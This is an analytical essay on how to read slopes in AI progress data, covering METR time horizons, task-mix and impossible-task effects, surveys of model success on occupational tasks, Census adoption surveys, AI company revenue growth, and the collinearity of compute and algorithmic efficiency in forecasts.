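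A shift in the mix of tasks could easily account for a change of one doubling. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Success rates varied by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

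In a made-up example, researchers split their requests to agents evenly between monitoring and code for running models, and the overall success rate is 52%. If the share of monitoring requests falls to 30%, the overall rate falls to 41% even though the agents are no worse. At b = 0.46, that drop looks like the loss of almost a full doubling. If researchers instead learn which jobs suit the agents and send them more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

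Impossible requests also shorten the measured 80% horizon. If nobody could complete 10% of the requests, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With an equally steep success curve, the measured horizon would be just over a third as long as it would be without the impossible requests. A constant share of impossible requests would leave the slope of the trend unchanged, but a rising share would lower it.

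### METR's tests of judgment

METR tried to narrow the gap between tests and real work in its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. This second-hand account doesn't give the success threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the horizon is 40 hours, the test horizon is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data. That gap would be smaller than Naam's 33-fold gap at 80%, as one would expect when the success curve for real work is flatter.

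Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These results are evidence of a large gap in performance between checkable tasks and tasks that require judgment, but measuring a slope requires results for successive models on the same tasks. A score of zero also hides progress, as a perfect score does. A model could become much better at designing evaluations before METR's staff found one of its designs useful.

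### When task length hardly matters

The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from a survey in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 ratings of 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of tasks. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and most took people between 1 and 10 hours. Workers with relevant experience rated responses to tasks in their own occupations from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or above counted as a success and meant that a manager would accept the response without edits.

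Across all models, 60% of responses succeeded, and success depended only weakly on task length:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(task length in minutes)

The success rate falls by only about 7 percentage points from its average when a task is ten times as long. Each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27 × 0.301 = 0.08, compared with about 0.6 on METR's tasks. When METR compared benchmarks, it treated horizons as meaningless if this drop per doubling, b, was below 0.25 for most models.

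The formula implies a 50% horizon of 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than 3 seconds. Neither would help an employer decide which tasks to give to AI.

Doubling times are just as misleading here. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 log-odds, or 0.35 a year. If ability grows by g a year, the horizon doubles g / b times a year. With these figures, it doubles 0.35 / 0.08 ≈ 4.4 times a year, or every 2.7 months, which is the doubling time that Mertens and colleagues report. METR's trend since 2023 has a longer doubling time of 4.3 months, but at b = 0.6 it implies growth of about 1.7 log-odds a year. The survey therefore gives a shorter doubling time than METR's trend, even though its growth in ability is only about a fifth as large.

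The yearly gain of 7.9 to 10 percentage points is easier to interpret because it doesn't require dividing by a number close to zero. Mertens and colleagues also use it in their forecast. If the trend continues, they expect leading models to reach success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030 on most tasks of this kind, at minimally sufficient quality. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so they expect AI to improve gradually across many jobs at once. METR's steeper curve would instead imply that AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a given length.

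The curve may be flat partly because workers estimated how long each task would take, and random errors in those estimates flatten it. Pooling different occupations could also hide a relation between task length and difficulty, but this seems less important because the curve stayed flat when the researchers controlled for occupation. In about half of the occupation groups they examined, task length had no statistically detectable effect.

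The survey is also only a partial test of real work. GPT-4 selected the tasks by estimating where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. The models received each task as a written request, without the shared history, colleagues and changing circumstances of an actual job. So a constant k is still an assumption for real work. Testing it would require success rates for successive models on a fixed mix of workplace tasks.

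## What does growth in users or revenue reveal about the rate of adoption?

Adoption figures avoid some of the problems with test tasks because they record people using AI in their own work and paying for it. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. But the slope of an adoption series depends on how many potential users are left, and the series often combines firms or products that grow at different speeds.

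### The rate and the ceiling

A successful product usually spreads quickly at first and more slowly as it runs out of new people to reach. The logistic model describes this with two parameters:

proportional growth per year = r · (1 − N/K)

Here N is the share of people or firms that use the product, K is the ceiling (the share that will eventually use it), and r is the growth rate when almost nobody uses it yet. The term in brackets is the fraction of eventual users who have not yet adopted the product. The measured slope is r times that fraction, so it is always lower than r.

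At 10% adoption, the slope is 0.9r if everyone will eventually adopt and 0.5r if the ceiling is 20%. Suppose an analyst measures growth of 0.45 log points a year at that level. Then r could be 0.5 with a ceiling of 100%, or 0.9 with a ceiling of 20%. The table shows the adoption rates each pair implies.

| | r = 0.5, K = 100% | r = 0.9, K = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Now | 10.0% | 10.0% |
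| One year later | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three years later | 33% | 19% |

For two years the curves stay within 1.3 percentage points of each other, although one product spreads almost twice as fast as the other among the people it can reach. Their growth rates differ more than their levels, falling from 0.47 to 0.42 in the first case and from 0.64 to 0.26 in the second. But a growth rate comes from the difference between two survey results, so sampling noise affects it more. An analyst can estimate the ceiling only once growth has clearly slowed.

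The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, adds people who adopt without waiting for others:

new adopters per year = (p + q · N/m) · (m − N)

Here m is the ceiling. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures adoption by people who act on their own initiative, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures adoption by people who follow existing users. When p = 0, this is the logistic model with r = q and K = m.

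In a made-up case with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, the number of users grows by 2.4 log points a year when 1% of eventual users have adopted, by 0.54 at 10%, and by 0.33 at 30%. Someone who fitted a line to each stage would conclude that adoption had slowed sharply, even though p, q and m had not changed.

Estimates of the Bass parameters also drift as more data are added. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) fitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. When observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation.

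They then simulated data from a true Bass model and found drift of about the same size, so a badly chosen model can't be the whole explanation. The estimates drift because a short, noisy series contains too little information to determine three parameters. In realistic conditions, the fit can underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. If the true ceiling were 100 million users and the true q 0.40, an early fit might give 80 million and 0.52. Each later fit would then seem to show a growing market and weakening imitation.

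No standard correction is available. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations, the drift in the estimates grew. A later reply, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002), found that the estimates can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on how skewed the diffusion curve is.

### How a reworded question added to the slope

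Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. It originally asked about use "in producing goods or services". Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, report that 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the share of firms using AI grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it reached about 9.6%.

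In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. The rate was 17.3% in the first survey with this wording, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. It reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to a table of the Bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Question | Start | End | Log points per year |
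|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | 3.7% (Sep 2023) | 9.6% (Sep 2025) | 0.48 |
| Any business function | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 24.6% (Oct 2026) | 0.40 |
| Both, joined together | 3.7% (Sep 2023) | 24.6% (Oct 2026) | 0.62 |

The joined series grows faster than either of its parts because it includes the jump between the two questions. The reported rate rose by 0.59 log points from September to November 2025. Two months of growth at the old pace would explain only 0.08, so the new wording probably added about 0.51, multiplying the rate by 1.7. Spread over three years, that adds 0.17 log points a year. A least-squares line through all the surveys would be steeper still, at roughly 0.68, because it gives extra weight to changes near the middle of the period.

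An analyst can remove the jump by estimating it along with the slope:

ln N = a + s·t + J·D

where D is 0 under the old wording and 1 under the new. This gives a slope s of about 0.47. It assumes that the wording multiplies every rate by the same factor, and Allen's results for separate industries suggest otherwise. The reported rate rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. The factor seems to be smaller where more firms already use AI. If it also shrinks as AI spreads, the rate will grow more slowly on the broad question than it would have on the narrow one. That could account for the difference between 0.40 and 0.48 without any slowdown in adoption.

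The slope also depends on the months an analyst picks. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) described use as hovering between 17% and 20% from December to May, with growth only among firms that had at least 20 employees. In Kent Applied's table, the rate grew at 0.26 log points a year until early May and at 0.55 from then until October. A change of sample doesn't seem to explain the faster growth. The Bureau draws a new sample every year, and the previous sample year ended on 26 July, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, but the rate rose only from 21.5% in the last survey of the old sample to 21.8% in the first survey of the new one.

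In a logistic model with fixed parameters, proportional growth can only fall. Here it rose on both questions (from 0.44 log points in the first year to 0.52 in the second on the old one), so a logistic fit has no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Large firms did seem to be levelling off in 2025. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart by the investment firm Apollo showing that the rate for firms with at least 250 employees peaked at around 14% in July, then fell to 12%. A diffusion model fitted that September would probably have put their ceiling near the peak. On the new question, the rate for these firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

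On 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, the Bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, as International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports. Nobody has established that the new name caused these shifts. Yet the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among firms that gave a definite answer. So whether adoption grew or shrank in those two weeks depends on how analysts treat the firms that don't know. Bonney and colleagues keep them in the total, but some earlier research on AI use left them out.

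### Users and how much they use

A survey of firms gives equal weight to a shop with three employees and a bank with thousands. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Other sources give even higher figures. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites an index from the payments company Ramp in which 55.9% of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, though Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms.

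A series that starts from a higher level should also grow more slowly proportionally. Allen reports that the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the year to November 2025, an increase of 0.27 log points. That is about half the 0.52 recorded in the firm survey over the year to September. If the ceiling is 100% for both, the logistic model implies that the log-odds of adoption rise by exactly r each year. This gives an r of 0.42 for workers and 0.56 for firms, so much of the difference in growth comes from the different levels. With lower ceilings, both values of r would be higher.

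Counting users also leaves out how much each of them uses AI:

total use = number of users × use per user

In log points, growth in total use equals growth in the number of users plus growth in use per user. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. In their sample, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If that rose to 15 hours, their total use would grow by 2.3 log points with no new users.

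OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold overall and 3.5-fold for its large reasoning models. These are yearly rates of 0.57 and 2.1 log points. The first rate is close to the recent growth rate of the share of US firms using AI, so if OpenAI's customers are typical, counting firms leaves out about half of the growth in requests. Requests also differ in how much work they involve, since a request to a large reasoning model is often a harder and longer job.

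### Faster total growth with no faster company

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $6 billion to $20 billion during 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion, by the companies' own statements. OpenAI therefore grew 3.3-fold and Anthropic 9-fold. For the two together,

combined growth factor = w₁·G₁ + w₂·G₂

where G₁ and G₂ are the companies' growth factors and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of revenue at the start of the year. In the table, the rows for 2026 and 2027 are hypothetical and assume that both companies keep growing exactly as they did in 2025.

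| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Combined growth | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6bn | $1bn | $7bn | – | 14% |
| 2025 | $20bn | $9bn | $29bn | 4.1-fold | 31% |
| 2026 (hypothetical) | $67bn | $81bn | $148bn | 5.1-fold | 55% |
| 2027 (hypothetical) | $222bn | $729bn | $951bn | 6.4-fold | 77% |

The combined growth rate rises every year even though neither company's own rate does, because the faster-growing company makes up more and more of the total. If the companies grow at s₁ and s₂ log points a year and have shares w₁ and w₂ of the total, the combined rate rises by w₁·w₂·(s₁ − s₂)² a year. At the end of 2025, it was rising by 0.21 a year. The increase is largest when the companies are equal in size and shrinks toward zero as one comes to dominate.

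Todd used this point to question whether AI revenue was really accelerating. He calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined growth rate was moving towards Anthropic's. Todd expects that once Anthropic has most of the revenue, it will either keep growing about 10-fold a year, which would be an acceleration for the whole field, or slow to OpenAI's pace because it has no more market share to take.

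The changing mix doesn't explain the growth in early 2026, however. If both companies had kept their 2025 growth rates, their combined revenue would have grown less than 5-fold a year in the first quarter, below Todd's figure of 8-fold. Anthropic's growth sped up. Its revenue tripled in those three months, which is equivalent to 81-fold a year. The forum post *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in early May. At its 2025 growth rate, it would have reached about $19 billion by then.

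That acceleration is real if the figures are right, but it may be brief. The post calls it "stupid" to extend the first quarter's rate to the end of the year, which would put annualised revenue at about $800 billion. Todd also thinks the pace can't last, because there is too little computing power to serve so many customers.

### Revenue and prices

Revenue adds price to the two factors in total use:

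revenue growth = growth in users + growth in use per user + growth in average price

If revenue doubles in a year while the average price halves, use has grown 4-fold, or by 1.39 log points, but revenue has grown by only half as many log points. Todd grants that price can differ from the value customers get, but thinks the price is more likely to be too low because open-source models provide strong competition.

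The average price can also rise even when no company changes its prices. Todd notes that Claude Mythos costs about five times as much as Anthropic's earlier models. If customers move 20% of their use to a model that costs five times as much, the average price rises by 80%, which adds 0.59 log points to revenue growth with no increase in use. OpenAI's figures show business customers making this kind of move, since requests to its large reasoning models grew much faster than requests overall.

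### Forecasting capability from revenue

The AI Futures Project now uses revenue in one of its three methods for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The other two methods use the time horizon and how much AI speeds up programmers.

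The revenue method assumes that the leading developer's revenue is an exponential function of capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen 10-fold for every 15 points:

revenue = A · 10^(ECI / 15)

The forecasters extend this curve, guess what the leading company's revenue would be when it first builds an automated coder, and read off the corresponding capability. Because the curve relates revenue to capability rather than to the date, the forecast changes when the pace of progress changes. At the current 15 points a year, the formula gives 10-fold annual revenue growth. If a shortage of data centres cut progress to 10 points a year, it would give 4.6-fold growth.

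The AI Futures Project lists several things the formula leaves out, including profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers. It also concedes that the relation may not be exponential. Its forecasters use their judgment to allow for this. Anthropic's revenue has grown 10-fold a year for several years, but they assume a current rate of 5- to 7-fold because they expect growth to slow soon.

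That adjustment changes the forecast date. In a hypothetical case where the automated coder arrives when revenue is 30 times today's, reaching that threshold takes 1.5 years at 10-fold annual growth, 1.9 years at 6-fold and 2.8 years at OpenAI's 3.3-fold. If the threshold is 100 times today's revenue, the times are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8 years. Past revenue data don't show which threshold is right.

Using the leading company's revenue adds another complication, because the leader can change. In the hypothetical table above, the leader's revenue goes from $6 billion to $20 billion, $81 billion and $729 billion. The growth rate rises from 3.3-fold to 4.1-fold and then 9-fold because the series switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, although neither company's own growth rate changes. If this series were fitted against a steadily rising capability index, each point of capability would seem to have become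 more valuable.

All three methods give similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging, though they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. Revenue and capability also affect each other, because better models attract customers and, as Todd points out, revenue pays for the computing power behind the next models. The figure of 10-fold per 15 points describes how revenue and capability have risen together. A company that made its model 15 points better without expanding its sales or data centres might see a much smaller increase in revenue.

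Comparing groups of users over the same period is a better test of whether capability drives use, because a trend common to all the groups can't explain differences between them. OpenAI did this for 19 kinds of business department, such as engineering and marketing, when it replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6. For each department, it measured the improvement on GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks, and the growth in the department's share of requests going to frontier models. Departments with larger improvements tended to have faster growth, with a correlation of 0.34. If the departments are independent observations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the result is compatible with a strong link or with none.

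## When compute and algorithms improve together, what does the slope measure?

An AI model's ability depends largely on how much computing power its developers used to train it and how efficiently their algorithms used that power. Both have grown by a roughly constant percentage a year for most of the past decade, so a trend line can't separate their effects.

Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Suppose compute grows at g₁ log points a year and algorithmic efficiency at g₂, and that a log point of each raises the horizon by θ₁ and θ₂ log points. Then

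measured slope = θ₁·g₁ + θ₂·g₂

The measured slope gives one equation with two unknowns. In the illustrative table below, compute grows by 1.5 log points a year, algorithmic efficiency by 1.0 and the horizon by 1.2.

| θ₁ (compute) | θ₂ (algorithms) | Slope now | Slope if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

All three rows fit the past perfectly, but they give completely different answers about a world with no new chips.

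Real series fluctuate around their trends, which helps a little in separating the effects of compute and algorithms. If the two causes have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.8 that factor is 1.7, which is tolerable. At ρ = 0.99 it is 7, and making up for it would take 50 times as many observations, while METR has time horizons for a few dozen models.

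### A learning curve without any learning

Economists know this problem from learning curves, which relate a product's cost to the total number of units made so far. Governments sometimes subsidise a new technology in the hope that making more of it will lower its cost. The economist William Nordhaus warned against relying on such curves in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), and a simple version of his model shows why.

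Let p be the rate at which cost falls and g the rate at which output grows. If output grows steadily, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so g can stand for both. Then

p = h + w·g

g = ε·p + z

Here w is the true learning exponent and h is the fall in cost that would happen anyway, for example because of advances in other industries. Lower prices raise demand with elasticity ε, and z is the growth in demand from all other causes. Solving the two equations gives

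p = (h + w·z) / (1 − w·ε)

g = (z + ε·h) / (1 − w·ε)

measured learning exponent = p / g = (h + w·z) / (z + ε·h)

Suppose there is no learning, so w = 0, and let h = 1%, z = 4% and ε = 1. Cost falls by 1% a year and output grows by 5%, so the measured exponent is 0.20. An analyst would conclude that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 13%, but a government that paid for a doubling would get no cost reduction from it.

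The error comes from h. When h is zero, the measured exponent equals w, however strongly buyers respond to price. When h is positive and buyers don't respond to price, the measured exponent is w + h/z, which is 0.25 in this example and even further from w.

Including a time trend in the regression can't separate h, estimated from the trend, from w, estimated from cumulative output. Summing past production smooths out its fluctuations, so the logarithm of cumulative output is almost a straight line over time, like the trend.

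### What wartime production revealed

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production during the Second World War. Military needs largely determined orders, so prices had little influence on demand. They also wanted a period in which output did not grow steadily, and wartime output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and production peaked at 400 a month that September. By the following spring production had dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

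The wartime data still show a fairly strong correlation between time and cumulative output, between 0.59 and 0.86 in the three datasets, but this is low enough for a regression to separate them. The basic equation was

monthly change in ln(cost) = −a − b · monthly change in ln(cumulative output)

where a is the time trend and b is the learning exponent.

| Data | b without a time trend | b with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the trend |
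|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices of the War Department | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

Nordhaus's ratio would have been misleading here too. In the first dataset, costs fell by 6.6% a month while cumulative output rose by 20.1%. Dividing 6.6 by 20.1 gives an exponent of 0.33, which is 1.5 times the estimate with a time trend.

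Lafond and his co-authors concluded that production experience and independent progress mattered about equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reached the same conclusion. The result is least secure for contract prices, where the learning effect loses statistical significance once the regression includes a trend and disappears if each series has its own trend. The split also depends on how much firms had produced before the war. Lafond and his colleagues had to estimate this, but no plausible estimate raised the trend's share above about 70%. They had no monthly figures for research spending, so some of the effect they attribute to experience may be due to research.

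### A causal model of the time horizon

AI developers' compute has not yet risen and fallen the way wartime production did. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore uses a causal model to forecast how a compute slowdown would affect AI time horizons.

The model starts by making the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

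Y = F(A·C)

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. Next, algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, λ is the duplication exponent, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

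growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that efficiency growth moves halfway to this value within months.

Finally, suppose that training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, and let γ be the number of log points by which the horizon rises for each log point of effective compute. Then

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Compute appears twice in this formula because it is used both to train larger models and to run the experiments that improve algorithms. Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves, a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

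### Measuring the effect of compute

To check that γ is constant, the team used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size and compute but share nearly the same training methods. One slope fitted all 30 data points reasonably well, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after the team corrected for how the models' compute was divided between size and data. The estimate of γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

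The evidence is limited because there are only two families, the team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. More importantly, the comparison tests only the effect of training compute, so it provides no evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would fit equally well.

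An estimate of γ lets us split past growth in effective compute between training compute and algorithms. METR's 207-day doubling time corresponds to growth of 1.22 log points a year. Dividing by the γ estimate of 0.454 gives 2.7 log points of annual growth in effective compute. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.5 log points, which leaves 1.2 for algorithms. The team itself obtained 1.27 log points, or 3.5-fold a year, using the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have compute estimates. The 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

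Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turned this estimate into a share:

algorithmic share = 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 46%

The confidence interval for algorithmic progress implies that algorithms' share of the slope is between 31% and 71%. The range is wide partly because the share is calculated by subtracting compute's contribution, so a modest error in γ changes it a lot. With METR's slope and the same compute growth, algorithms' share would be 57% if γ were 0.35 and 26% if γ were 0.60.

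Even knowing the exact share would not be enough to predict what happens when growth in compute slows. The next table starts from a 7-month doubling time and shows the eventual result under three assumptions about what drives algorithmic progress.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on compute | 9.6 months | 15 months |
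| Experimental compute and human researchers | about 13 months | about 6 years |
| Experimental compute alone | 14 months | growth fades towards zero |

The first row assumes that the 46% from algorithms continues whatever happens to compute. The middle row uses a rough calculation by Whitfill and colleagues, in which OpenAI's research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Tadepalli treats the 46% as the growth that software would supply if compute were held fixed, but in the model that produced the estimate, holding compute fixed would also slow algorithmic progress.

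### How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own computing budget, which the news site The Information published in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. They forecast that models will then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

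A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth towards them takes place after it. Suppose that two years from now the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14. A milestone three doublings away would still arrive on time, after 21 months. One that is eight doublings away would take 24 months for the first 3.4 doublings and another 64 for the rest, for a total of 88 months instead of 56.

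The flattening among the largest models would lengthen the delay. When the team let γ decline as compute grew, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Two assumptions matter most for these dates. The first is that horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. In METR's data, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.5 times as fast as over the whole series. If the proportional rule is right, growth in research compute must have sped up by the same factor. If it did not, something else, such as training models to reason, raised the horizon, and the forecast uses the wrong ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

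The second assumption is that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without additional compute. In the model, a million additional AI researchers would change nothing without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such acceleration, so the delays they forecast are not evidence that it won't happen.

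### The Lucas critique

A relation that held in the past can also break down because people respond to the change being studied. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976. For years, high inflation had accompanied low unemployment, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The slope that economists had measured depended on the policy in force at the time.

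Collinearity prevents an analyst from separating the effects of compute and algorithms in past data. Even an analyst who has separated them faces the Lucas critique if those effects depend on choices that people would make differently under new conditions.

The proportional rule for time horizons assumes that developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same way. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its compute for training and 90% for experiments, the split that Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks. When its total compute stops growing, it raises the training share to 20%. Training compute doubles, while experimental compute falls by only 11%. With a γ of 0.454, the horizon rises by 37%. Having less compute for experiments eventually slows algorithmic progress and reduces the gain to about 30%. That still equals two and a half months of progress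 at the old pace, whereas the rule predicts no gain.

A developer can make this change only a few times, so it would soften a slowdown rather than prevent one. Companies short of chips might also hire more researchers or concentrate on efficiency. But Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for compute and staff, so a fall in funding would probably slow the growth of both.

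Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on structural parameters, such as those describing technology and people's preferences. By this standard, γ is a better basis for forecasts than the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, because it is estimated by comparing models of different sizes and doesn't depend on how a company divides its budget.

### Four estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have also tried to measure algorithmic efficiency directly, by asking how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. Their estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

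The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli reports that they found the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated faster progress using the capability index from their Rosetta Stone paper. That same month, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match earlier models' capabilities falls.

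| What stays the same | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting text (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Time horizon (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| Score on a capability index (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | about 6-fold | very wide |
| A capability that earlier models had reached (MIRI's team) | – | 16 to 60 |

The first three estimates are compatible, given their uncertainty. There is also reason to expect the first to be the lowest, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train models further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. This further training can raise a time horizon or a benchmark score without making the model better at predicting text.

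Catch-up progress differs from the leading developer's progress because a developer that is behind can copy published methods or train its model on the answers of a stronger one. The compute that went into the stronger model isn't counted in the trailing developer's total. The rate of catch-up helps estimate how soon smaller companies could reproduce today's best models, but a high rate doesn't imply that the leading developer, which has nobody to copy, could get 16 or 60 times as much out of its own compute each year.

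The cost of running a model is yet another quantity. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The raw price of a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Some of that drop came from better hardware, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training so that a smaller model could do the same work.

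Collinearity also affects the estimate for text prediction. If the models trained with the most compute also tended to have the most efficient algorithms, comparing published models can overstate the effect of one and understate the effect of the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a separate analysis by Whitfill suggests correcting for this could reduce the estimate of total progress since 2012 by a factor of about ten. That would lower it from 22,000-fold to about 2,200-fold, or 2.0-fold a year over eleven years.

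The choice of estimate changes the split between compute and algorithms. Tadepalli calculates an algorithmic share of 40% from the text-prediction estimate and 52% from the capability index. The choice also affects estimates of the returns to research, which forecasters calculate by dividing efficiency growth by the growth of research effort.

### Why there is no single rate

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations on a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. In each ablation, they replaced one part with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

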